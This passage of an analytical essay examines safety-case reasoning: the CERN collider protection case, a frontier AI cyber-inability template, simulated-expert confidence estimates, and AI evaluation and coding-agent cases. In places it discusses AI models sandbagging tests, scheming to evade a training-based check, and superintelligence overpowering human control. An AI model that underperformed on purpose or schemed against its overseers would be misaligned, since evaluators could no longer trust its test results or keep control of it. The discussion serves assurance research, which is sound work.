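H AND NOT D1 AND NOT D2 AND NOT D3 AND NOT D4 IMPLIES T

H is false if an undamaged interlock system is too slow, because the message would then be late without any of the four failures. It therefore helps to split H into two claims. The first is that the message takes less than 100 microseconds when nothing is wrong, which engineers can measure. The second is that only these four failures can delay it further, which needs support from a failure analysis.

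Eliminative argumentation can record the same doubt. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues attach an undercutting defeater to the step that combines the design errors, stating that some relevant errors may not have been identified. This is the negation of a completeness side-claim. Diemert and colleagues accept that listing doubts only replaces the question "Do the subclaims fully support the claim?" with "Have we found all the doubts?" They would answer the second question by citing experienced people and a systematic method, and they expect some doubt to remain. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for much the same evidence for a side-claim. The two methods differ mainly in what an author may do when that evidence is insufficient.

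*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out the stricter treatment. Once somebody attaches a defeater, the claim it affects and everything above it, including the top claim, become "unsupported". The safety case's author can refute the defeater and keep it in the case as a comment. If the doubt is correct, the author has to change the case, and perhaps the system, or accept the doubt as a residual risk.

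Once the author accepts D4 as a residual risk, the rules of Assurance 2.0 treat D4 as false. T can then count as true and the case can be closed, with the accepted risk and its justification recorded. The doubt remains in both versions. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to decide whether it is tolerable, whereas in an eliminative case the author can show it and leave that decision to the reader. Diemert and colleagues want each rule to specify how much residual doubt is acceptable, but they are still researching how to combine different amounts.

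Assurance 2.0 also allows purely eliminative arguments, which support a claim by trying to refute its exact opposite. To argue that a light works, for example, the author adds the claim "the light is faulty" and tries to refute it by ruling out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring. Under the printed rules, however, refuting all three leaves "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, because the light might have some other fault. The software therefore wouldn't mark the light as working. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the inference is valid if the light is faulty *only* when one of the listed faults is present, which is the completeness claim again.

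### What the CERN case found

Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that assesses safety-critical software, developed the case with researchers at universities in Canada and Italy. Three of the company's engineers and a doctoral student wrote it from public documents about a system that was already running. A later evaluation, *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), counts 506 nodes, or boxes in the diagram, including 146 claims, 70 items of evidence and 105 defeaters. The 2023 paper reports 509 nodes.

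The team rated how well the public documents dealt with each defeater. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the ratings:

| How the documents deal with the doubt | Team's rating | After CERN's review |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 13 | 23 |
| Understood | 50 | 57 |
| Some understanding | 24 | 14 |
| Not explored | 6 | 3 |
| Residual risk | 9 | 7 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 105 |

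Ten relevant doubts remained that the documents didn't deal with: seven residual risks and three unexplored scenarios. Millet and colleagues write that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks" in the protection system. Viger and colleagues claim only that the ten were relevant and that the public documents didn't cover them in detail. The weaker claim is safer, because the team had originally put 15 doubts in these two categories and CERN's experts could point to existing safeguards for five of them. The machine may therefore have safeguards that the public documents don't describe.

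Viger and colleagues also report a precision of 100% and a recall of 94%. CERN's experts agreed that all 102 doubts the team had considered relevant were relevant, and they identified six more that the team had missed or misclassified, which gives a recall of 102/108. This figure has the same weakness as the score of 10|10, because it covers only doubts that somebody identified. If another 50 relevant doubts had escaped everyone, the true recall would be 102/158, or 65%. The CERN experts also co-wrote the evaluation, and they reviewed a list that the team had already drawn up.

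CERN's engineers made 20 technical and editorial comments, explaining, for example, what the interlock signal does if the power fails. The team also used the case, including its unresolved doubts, to propose performance indicators for monitoring the protection system. CERN replied that its existing software for analysing each run already tracked these indicators. Neither paper reports that the case led to any change to the collider.

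### Time, size and upkeep

The team spent about two weeks reading, seven weeks writing and two weeks on internal review. Viger and colleagues record 91.9 workdays, or between five and six finished nodes a day. The breakdown covers only four people, so it seems to leave out most of the time of the five colleagues who reviewed the draft, as well as that of CERN's experts.

Viger and colleagues call this effort negligible compared with the ten years it took to build the collider and the roughly $200 million spent on its protection system. Even at $2,000 a day, the work would have cost less than 0.1% of that sum. But almost any analysis would cost little compared with a particle collider. A manager would want to know what the same four people could have found in 92 days with an ordinary failure analysis, and they leave that comparison to future work.

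The company's engineers consider the case medium-sized. Seven industrial cases that Diemert and Joyce described in a 2020 practitioner report had between 14 and 513 nodes, and only the largest was bigger than CERN's. The CERN case is incomplete, because it covers beam losses but not the protection system's other main task, dealing with magnets that suddenly stop being superconducting.

Evidence about readability comes mostly from the team's own experience. Its members, spread over two continents, relied on software that could search the diagram and collapse branches. Early drafts used "signal", "communicate" and "provide" for the same kind of message, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the differences were deliberate. The team had to agree on common terms and revise the whole case. Critical Systems Labs makes the software and so has a commercial interest in the method, but the confusion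 over terms is awkward to admit, which makes the account of it fairly credible.

BlackBerry QNX also had to write for more than one kind of reader. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company drew one version of a case in the format that external auditors expected and built a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers. The company later added eliminative argumentation to its diagrams and reports that this exposed its arguments to a "harsh, cold light".

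The CERN team made 2,543 additions, changes and deletions to produce 506 nodes, or about five per node. They made these edits while writing the case, and neither paper describes updating it after a change to the collider. Millet and colleagues found old versions useful and wanted software that would show which other branches a change affects, because similar branches can need the same edit. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also complained about poor tools, as well as poor integration with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced people.

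### Whether engineers can write deductive steps

Nobody has reported how many steps in the CERN case are deductive, but some come close. The team argues that the graphite block will never exceed its safe temperature if it can absorb the heat of one beam and has time to cool after each dump. This conclusion follows if "time to cool" means enough time to return to its starting temperature, and if nothing else heats the block. Adding up the delays to get 378 microseconds is also deductive, given the side-claim that there are no other delays. Practising engineers can evidently write such steps when the claims concern heat or time. This is some evidence for Rushby's reply that the difficulty lies in assurance itself, since the hard part is justifying the side-claims.

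The step just below the top claim is harder to make deductive. The team splits protection of the collider into one claim for each of the four subsystems, but these claims don't establish that the subsystems work together. One branch includes the claim that the dumping system's absorbers will safely absorb stray beams. The absorbers can cope with normal beams, but the dumping system doesn't control how densely the particles are packed. The team recorded this doubt as a defeater and later answered it with an argument from the branch about the beam monitors.

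The team found six such links between branches, all of them at or just below defeaters. Assurance 2.0 would have required a side-claim that the four subsystems together are enough, which might have prompted the team to look for these links from the start. But each engineer had written about a different subsystem, and they found the links by discussing unresolved doubts in joint reviews. Perhaps none of them knew enough about all four subsystems to justify that side-claim when they drew the top of the diagram.

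## A language model and cyberattack capability: test scores in an AI safety case

CERN's engineers had to show that a machine would do its job, but the developer of a large language model may have to show that its system can't do something, such as help people break into computer networks. The main evidence is test scores, and low scores support the developer's argument.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outlined such an argument for developers to fill in, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute. The template is for an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that the model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, even if nothing prevents people from misusing it. They chose this type because it is the simplest, and because developers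 in 2024 largely relied on it, whether or not they said so. AISI describes the template as a proof of concept. A full safety case would also have to cover, for example, the developer's safety culture and staff training.

### From the top claim to a test score

One branch of the template runs as follows, with each claim supporting the one above it:

- Top claim: deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
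  - The model would not raise the abilities of people who use conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards.
    - It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - It can't score above the apprentice's threshold on a set of tasks about finding weaknesses.
        - It can't do so in one particular kind of test, in which a computer scores the tasks and a person may help the model along.
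          - It did not do so when the developer ran that test. *Evidence: the test results and an independent review of them.*

A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with no background in security, and an apprentice has worked in security for one to three years. The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the contestant tries to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can score them easily because the contestant either finds the string or doesn't.

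Goemans and colleagues don't label their steps as deductive or inductive. Each step has a side-claim, however, and becomes deductive if the side-claim says enough:

| Claim that the step supports | What the side-claim must say | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Raising attackers' abilities, and novel attacks, are the only ways the model could make cyber risk unacceptable | None; an assumption that covers only part of this |
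| Conventional attacks | A model that can't help with the chosen scenarios can't help with any other serious one | Expert risk analysis |
| Help for a non-expert | A model below the thresholds can't give this help in real life | Claims about the tasks and the thresholds |
| Score on the tasks | The chosen kinds of test cover every way an attacker could use the model | Expert opinion |
| Score in one kind of test | The test brought out everything that an attacker could bring out | Claims about the testers' effort and about deliberate underperformance |

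Trying to make the top step deductive exposes two gaps. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and give no evidence for the side-claim on the grounds that the two kinds are opposites. But their definitions allow attacks that are neither. A conventional attack uses well-understood, currently observed techniques, while a novel attack uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that nobody knows yet. Suppose a researcher has published a method of attack that no criminal has tried. It isn't conventional, because nobody currently observes it, and it isn't novel, because people know about it. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would close the gap, but the claim about novel attacks would then have to cover cases like this one too.

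The other gap is that the template defines "uplift" as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. A model that lets a non-expert launch a hundred times as many crude attacks provides no uplift in this sense, though it could greatly increase the harm. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to further research. Until the template accounts for them, the subclaims could all be true of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

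The next step down depends on testing the "easiest" scenarios, those that require the least skill. If a model can't help with these, Goemans and colleagues consider it unlikely that there is another area of high concern. The word "unlikely" makes this step inductive. To be deductive, it would need a side-claim that any model able to help with a harder attack could also help with one of the chosen easy ones. That is roughly true of people, who learn the basics first, but language models can have very uneven abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, describes threat modelling that starts with the most severe outcomes and historical disasters such as the NotPetya malware. A developer could use both methods and investigate any scenario found by only one of them.

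The step from task scores to real attacks relies on the side-claim that the tasks and thresholds are "adequate". According to the template, this means that a low score implies that the scenario is no cause for concern. Goemans and colleagues divide the side-claim into two claims that evidence can support or weaken, namely that the tasks predict real ability and that the thresholds match what real people can do. Without this division, the side-claim would only be the premise that if the subclaims are true, so is the claim, which can be added to any argument to make it valid. Researchers could check the thresholds by giving the tasks to apprentices who have only a search engine, although volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would.

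### What ten failures show

The claim at the bottom of the branch is that the model did not score above the threshold. This concerns a past result, and evidence can establish it almost completely. The claim above it is about what the model *can* do, and for that claim the number of attempts matters.

If a model attempts a task ten times and always fails, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, at 95% confidence. This is the calculation for reactor software with success and failure exchanged. To bring the upper limit below 1%, testers need 299 failures in a row.

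An attacker can also try more than once. With a success rate of 26%, ten attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing ten tests in a row, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts with it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The side-claim about thresholds must therefore account for how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

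Comparing a model with people adds another source of error. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of a large collection of tasks, and a model solves 12 of 40 tasks drawn at random from it. The model's score of 30% was below the apprentices' rate, but at 95% confidence, its success rate on the whole collection could be as high as about 44%. The apprentices' 40% is uncertain too if it comes from a small group.

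Random sampling is also less suited to this problem than to a reactor, because attackers choose what to attempt. Suppose a test covers twenty kinds of task equally, and a model always solves one kind and never solves the others. Its average score is 5%, but an attacker will use it for the kind it solves. The developer therefore needs results for each kind of task as well as the average.

### Doubts that more attempts don't remove

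These calculations cover only the possibility that a capable model failed by chance. A developer who ran each task a million times would still need separate subclaims about the tasks, the testers' effort, future tools and the model's behaviour under test.

The test tasks have to represent real attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, somebody has hidden a string for the contestant to find, but a real attacker may not know whether there is anything to find. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a project in which experts use test results to estimate how much a model would help with parts of a cyberattack. Jakub Krys, who works on such risk models, says in an online discussion that some experts thought the task they were given was not really relevant to the step they had to assess. If the experts are right, even a precise score on that task is weak evidence about the attack.

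The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Goemans and colleagues write that tools such as a web browser, software that guides the model through a long task, and extra training can dramatically improve its performance. They want testers to keep improving the setup until further effort makes little difference. The effort required depends on the attacker in the scenario. A government, for example, may have private collections of software weaknesses that the testers can't use for training.

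The claim at the bottom of the branch, "the model did not exceed the threshold in March", will still be true in December. But the side-claim can go out of date, because better tools may appear after the test and let an attacker get more out of the same model. It therefore needs a time limit, such as "no tools available before the next review would raise the score above the threshold". Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring public rankings of AI systems for new techniques, but admit that some people have reasons to keep improvements secret.

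They recommend a conservative threshold to allow for hidden data and later improvements. This works only if the margin is larger than the improvement. If better tools could double a model's score, the threshold has to be below half the score that would cause concern.

Finally, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. They suggest checking for it by training the model on correct solutions. They argue that a model hiding its abilities couldn't get around this training without a sudden, large jump in capability. Tracking how related models improve with scale, they say, can provide some evidence against such a jump. Even without a jump, the check can fail if the model can't learn from the chosen solutions but could solve the tasks in another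 way.

### Asking fifty simulated experts

Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried to quantify doubts like these in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, each told to play one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds.

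Barrett and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability that each of the template's eight defeaters is correct. They ran the whole process ten times:

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
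| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
| Testers have limited knowledge of improvements to models | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and get around the training check | 19% | 5 |

The small variation shows that the method is repeatable, which Barrett and colleagues count in its favour, but not that the estimates are accurate. All 50 "experts" were the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 50 people with different training. Several defeaters in the table also state only that something *may* happen, which is easy to agree with. An estimate of 66% that evaluators may choose biased tasks doesn't measure how much the bias would change a score.

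Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They chose questions that were posted after the model's training data ended and whose answers were known by the time of the study. The simulated panel's estimates were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened closer to 30% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated. The result also may not apply to doubts about a safety case, which are a different kind of question and often have no later outcome to check against.

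*Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates language models as a source of risk estimates, but notes that they can produce confident but poorly grounded figures and are not explicitly trained for probabilistic reasoning. The written reasons behind an estimate may be more useful in a safety case than the estimate itself, because a reviewer can dispute them.

### Detecting an attack and withdrawing the model

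The developer can't write test tasks for novel attacks, since nobody knows what they will look like. The template instead relies on monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. It attaches this evidence directly to the claim that the model poses *no* risk of novel attacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an argument should connect the evidence to the claim. The missing argument would be hard to write, because monitoring can limit the harm from a new attack but doesn't prevent the first one. Monitoring also offers little protection if the developer has published the model for anyone to copy.

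Barrett and colleagues sketch an argument with a more modest claim, that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They divide the seven days into one for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for withdrawing the model. A side-claim states that the three stages follow one another without delay. Each stage also has its own evidence and side-claim, and they multiply the confidence in the two:

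| Stage | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Withdrawal within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

These inputs are illustrations, not results from the simulated panel. Multiplying the three stages gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.218

or 21.8%. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees nothing and the lower bound is 0%. If the assessor is 80% sure that there are no delays between the stages, the product falls to 17%.

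In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example and argued that the product, 21.8%, is exact because the three stages are cumulative subclaims. They read 81% as the probability of a timely revision given timely detection, and 56% as the probability of a timely withdrawal given both.

This is correct if the assessors meant the numbers that way. The phrase "within five days of detection" defines when the five days begin, but not whether the 81% applies only to attacks that the developer detected within a day. Barrett and colleagues point out that the stages may share staff, budgets and research. Suppose timely revision has a probability of 81% over all attacks, but 95% when detection was quick, because both depend on the same well-run team. The product is then 0.48 × 0.95 × 0.56, or 25.5%.

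Even a correct product gives the exact confidence only for the claim that every stage meets its own deadline. The seven-day claim can still be true when a stage misses its deadline. If detection takes two days and revision takes three, the developer has missed a deadline but still has two days to withdraw the model. So, ignoring the doubt about delays, 21.8% is a lower bound on confidence in the seven-day claim.

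The deductive step also depends on how one reads the last deadline, which is one day after the top claim becomes false. Strictly, the top claim becomes false when the model starts to pose an unacceptable risk, whether or not anybody has noticed. The three stages add up to seven days only if the last day starts when the revised safety case shows that the claim is false. A reviewer checking the step's validity can find this ambiguity without estimating probabilities.

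Taking the model offline within seven days also helps only if an attack can't do too much damage in that time. In Barrett and colleagues' invented example, the evidence is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of detection. The argument also needs a side-claim that attacks with AI won't do damage faster. The historical record can't easily support that, because the argument is about attacks unlike earlier ones.

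### What Barrett and colleagues concluded about numbers

The calculation contains seven assigned probabilities, two for each stage and one for the absence of delays. Barrett and colleagues worked out that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require each to be about 99.3% if all seven were equal, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. They consider such confidence extremely difficult to reach for claims about future attacks and executives' decisions, and a complete safety case would contain many more such claims. They leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require.

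Barrett and colleagues found the numbers more useful for setting priorities. In their example, refuting the doubt about detection raises overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt that executives would follow the emergency plan raises it only to 20%. These gains, together with guesses about how likely each doubt is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve, suggest investigating detection first. The inputs are again invented, but a team that disagrees with the order can look for the input that caused it. Barrett and colleagues recommend the Assurance 2.0 process despite its unreliable totals, because it makes people examine the argument systematically. They also want reviewers from outside the company to look for defeaters.

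Under that process, a serious doubt about detection would have ruled out the calculation. Attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes succeed for long periods, so Barrett and colleagues think this doubt is quite likely to be correct. They say a serious doubt that nobody could remove would make the case fail, and they assume this one is minor only to try out the method.

A safety case can instead include a probability in the claim itself, as nuclear engineers do. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, intended to support claims about the probability of a given amount of damage. Such a claim can be true even if some attacks succeed, so it avoids the template's requirement of "no risk". The template's developers chose a qualitative threshold because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve.

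### When a leaf claim becomes false

As of 2026, leading models can complete long simulated attacks. They would presumably score above an apprentice's threshold on the template's tasks, so the inability claim no longer fits them. Barrett and colleagues assumed in early 2025 that cyber risk was still at the lower end of the scale, where rough numbers might be good enough. That assumption is also out of date.

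In a deductive version of the template, the top claim loses its support if the model scores above the threshold in one scenario, however good the other results are. The claim about non-experts then lacks a necessary subclaim, so it no longer supports the claim about conventional attacks, which in turn no longer supports the top claim.

The top claim may still be true. High scores in a simulation don't prove that a model would help a non-expert attack a real power station, where people defend the network. The developer might also block dangerous requests or restrict access to the model. Such measures can't be used in an inability argument, because its premise is that the model would be harmless without them.

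This strictness suits the subject because an attacker needs only one method that works. A model that helps with one serious kind of attack is dangerous even if it does badly at nineteen others. A developer who averaged the results, or argued that nineteen reassuring ones *suggest* an acceptable risk, could overlook the one that matters most.

The disadvantage is that the logic treats a narrow failure like a complete one. If the threshold is 40%, the top claim loses its support whether the model scores 41% or 95%, although the danger may be very different. A decision-maker therefore needs to see the score as well as the verdict. The developer may also have good reason to think the threshold was too low, but has to argue openly, with evidence, for a new one. Otherwise people could raise the threshold whenever a model crossed it.

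A developer that still believes deployment is acceptable must say why. If the step were inductive, it could keep the old argument and call the top claim somewhat less likely, but a deductive step requires it to replace the failed claim, most obviously with one about safeguards. The developer then makes what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, claiming that the model can't cause the harm *given* the existing safeguards.

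Test results are weak evidence for that argument too, for many of the same reasons. If ten attempts to get past a safeguard fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, and attackers may later find methods that the testers didn't know. Feakins and colleagues would look for evidence from throughout the system's life, including changes to training that limit dangerous abilities. They compare this with aerospace, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, not just from crash-free tests.

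## An AI document-evaluation system: an argument that mixes kinds of reasoning

Most steps in the cyber template needed a side-claim that was hard to support. One response is to stop trying to make every step deductive. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety cases need five kinds of reasoning, each for a different part of the argument.

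They reviewed 112 studies and contrasted AI with older engineering. In their account, traditional safety cases rely mostly on deduction because engineers build a system to a specification and can predict what its parts will do. Developers of a large AI model discover many of its abilities only after training it. They often have no correct answers to test it against, and companies that use the model may depend on a supplier who changes it without notice. These difficulties with AI are real, but the contrast is exaggerated, because Bloomfield and Rushby find that steps in existing safety cases are often inductive too.

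### Five kinds of reasoning

Lee and colleagues illustrate the five kinds with small invented examples:

- *Deductive* reasoning derives safety from a system's design, its controls or a fixed rule. An AI system without external network access, for example, can't leak sensitive data.
- *Inductive* reasoning generalises from observations. People have used two earlier versions of a language model safely for over a year, and the new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so it is safe too.
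- *Abductive* reasoning looks for the best explanation of a failure. Engineers suspect that a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating is making a system crash. They fix the memory leak, the crashes stop, and they conclude that the leak was the cause.
- *Statistical* reasoning puts numbers on uncertainty. An organisation's limit for a risk score is 0.25, and tests and field data give the system 0.18, so the organisation accepts it.
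- *Analogical* reasoning relies on a similar system. A new diagnostic tool differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years, so it is safe as well.

The labels can mislead. In the statistical example, the step from "the score is 0.18" to "the score is below 0.25" is arithmetic and therefore deductive. The uncertainty is in the estimate of 0.18, which Rushby would also put at the end of the argument. The network example isn't deductive as it stands, because data can also leave on a memory stick or in a printed report.

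### Four layers and a missing premise

The longest example of deduction is an AI system that evaluates documents. It has four safety layers:

- Policy: the organisation classified the system's risk and approved it before deployment.
- Testing: the system passed the fairness and robustness tests for high-risk systems with more than 95% success.
- Control: only approved users can change the model's parameters.
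- Monitoring: the organisation detects and logs incidents and changes in the model's behaviour within 24 hours.

Somebody has also verified the interfaces between the layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the system is acceptable and safe.

This conclusion could be false even if everything above is true. Suppose the system evaluates 10,000 grant applications a year and mishandles 4% of them, all from people writing in a second language. If the 95% is an overall success rate, the system passes. The approvals are in order and nobody has tampered with the model, but 400 applicants get an unfair result.

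If "acceptable" means "meets the criteria for all four layers", the step is valid by definition, but the top claim adds nothing to the subclaims. If "acceptable" refers to actual harm, the argument needs the further premise that any system meeting these criteria does no more than a tolerable amount of harm. To support that premise, someone would have to work out which errors the organisation can tolerate, how many, and for whom.

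"Deductive" therefore seems to describe where the subclaims come from (rules and design), not how strongly they support the conclusion. Lee and colleagues also classify arguments from a model's trained refusals as deductive. If a model refuses every harmful request, no harmful request succeeds, so that step is valid. But their example covers only "tested scenarios", and the step from those scenarios to every request is inductive.

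They illustrate the other four kinds with separate systems, but the document-evaluation system could need all of them. Its operators would use statistics to estimate the error rate from a random sample of documents, and induction to draw conclusions from tests that aren't a random sample. If the system suddenly started rejecting applications that contain tables, they would use abduction to find the cause. They might also argue by analogy from another department's experience with a similar system. Rushby's rule allows all four kinds in support of leaf claims and excludes them only from the steps above those claims.

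### Making an update deductive

Suppose the supplier of the underlying language model releases a new version. The organisation could use the inductive argument about updates. Write Y for the claim that the earlier versions were safe in use, B for the claim that the new version does at least as well on every safety benchmark, and N for the claim that the new version is safe:

Y AND B SUGGESTS N

The missing premise, M, is that any version that does at least as well on these benchmarks as versions that were safe in use is also safe in use. With M, the step becomes

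M AND Y AND B IMPLIES N

M is too broad to investigate as a single claim, but three narrower claims would support it. The first is that the benchmarks cover every kind of failure that matters in document evaluation. The second is that each benchmark score predicts how often the corresponding failure happens in use. The third is that the documents and the way people use the system stay much the same.

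The organisation can support the last claim for a limited time by comparing each month's documents with those of earlier months.

The claim about prediction needs a track record. If 59 updates passed the benchmarks and none turned out worse in use, the formula for failure-free tests would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such updates are worse. At six updates a year, that would take almost ten years. By then the supplier would probably be training its models differently, so the early updates would be weak evidence about the later ones.

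The claim that the benchmarks cover every relevant failure is the hardest to support. An engineer can read a conventional program and establish that it never uses an applicant's address. Nobody can establish this by reading the parameters of a large neural network, and Lee and colleagues write that such a network's internal mechanisms are not interpretable in causal terms. A trained model may also fail in ways that nobody expected.

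Therefore, nobody could support M well enough today for decisions with serious consequences. Even Y is doubtful, because rejected applicants seldom learn that an evaluation was wrong, so a year without complaints is weak evidence that the system made no errors in that time.

The organisation could support a more modest claim by drawing 299 of last month's applications at random, having experts evaluate them, and comparing the experts' results with the new version's. If the new version makes no errors, the same formula gives 95% confidence that its error rate on such documents is below 1%. The side-claims, including the claim that the supplier won't change the model, are much like those for reactor software, and people can investigate them. But the conclusion is now about an error rate, and somebody still has to decide whether that rate is safe enough.

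### Two hundred tenders without right answers

Lee and colleagues apply their proposal to a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Two people normally score each bid, and the pilot replaces one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. There are no definitive correct scores, so the top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

The evidence comes from 200 synthetic tenders. The inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% for pairs that included an AI and 3.0% for pairs of humans. One argument is inductive and is based on this comparison, while the other is statistical and uses a 5% limit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the organisation can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

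The missing premise is that reviewers who agree as often as before are also as fair and safe as before. This is not always true, since two reviewers with the same prejudice against small firms could agree every time. The paper defines risk along nine dimensions, including fairness, security and privacy, but gives a result only for inconsistency.

Another problem is that Lee and colleagues apply the 5% limit to two different quantities. In one place, they apply it to the difference between the two processes, which is −0.2 percentage points. An AI process with 7.9% inconsistency would then still count as no worse than a human one with 3.0%. Elsewhere, they apply the limit to the AI process's own inconsistency of 2.8% and report 95% confidence that it holds.

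The 2.8% can't come from simply counting inconsistent tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6. Six inconsistent tenders wouldn't justify 95% confidence, because a process with a true rate of 5% would produce six or fewer about 12% of the time. A finer measure, such as several scores per tender, might justify it, but a reviewer would need to know what that measure was.

Lee and colleagues want each claim to state which kind of reasoning supports it. Each kind has a "pass condition" that determines whether the author has used it properly. They leave for future work how uncertainty should carry over from one kind to another. For example, if engineers are only 80% sure that they found the cause of a failure, it is unclear how that doubt should affect a failure rate estimated on the assumption that they fixed it.

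### A coding agent under the deductive rule

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) keep the deductive rule in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett also led the earlier study with simulated experts. The new paper is about RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI coding agent to write the software for its robots, which work alongside people.

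The top claim is that the agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million. The argument divides this probability between human malice, the agent's mistakes, and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The side-claim is that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one of the three branches. With it, the step is deductive. (It would be enough for every scenario to belong to *at least* one, since counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high.)

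The next step down has a gap. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the agent's actions on the company's own systems. The limit for the robots' code, 1/40,000, uses the entire allowance for scheming. The other pathway has no numerical limit, so the total could exceed the allowance. Barrett and colleagues note that they have not yet set these allocations. A reviewer can find the gap by adding up the limits, without any evidence about the agent.

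They ask whether the top claim *would* follow if the assumptions and side-claims were true, the evidence satisfactory and the defeaters resolved, because they don't expect such an early draft to be valid. The 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation, much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they consider the case too immature for confidence figures. They therefore have RobotCorp decide whether to pay for more controls and evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

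The weakest steps are about the model itself. One branch comes from a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that Gemini 2.5 lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming inside Google. To do so, it argued, a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Barrett and colleagues examine the idealisations behind this argument. An idealisation can be useful without being literally true, like the frictionless surfaces of physics. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls these "felicitous falsehoods".

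None of the four idealisations that Barrett and colleagues examine qualifies. They had already replaced one, and the other three lack sufficient evidence: that stealth in an AI is equivalent to stealth in a human, that situational awareness has exactly three components, and that a model without stealth and situational awareness can't cause unacceptable harm. They record these as defeaters. An earlier review had also found that the tests only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the two abilities, so both the leaf claims and the steps above them are in doubt. They expect to remove the branch from the next version.

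### An argument about superintelligence

The appendix on uncertainty applies the same method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that building superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with current techniques would be catastrophic for civilisation. Barrett and colleagues reconstruct the argument from four subclaims: superintelligence can be reached with current techniques, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human control, and the first lethal failure would be final.

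When the step is read as deductive, the subclaim about reachability is unnecessary, because a claim that begins "if anyone builds it" doesn't depend on whether anyone can. Reachability matters for the further claim that governments should sign a treaty now to prevent anyone from building it. Barrett and colleagues point out that this claim also needs support for the treaty's urgency and for its being the best remedy, which the book argues much less fully.

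They then distinguish four situations by how far people can check a claim about a system:

| Situation | How people evaluate the argument |
|---|---|
| The system exists and people can test it directly | Check the answer against the system |
| The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | Check part of the answer and state the remaining doubt |
| The system doesn't exist yet, but is of a known kind | Compare the argument with precedent and mature theory |
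| The system is unlike anything before it | Have peers review the reasoning |

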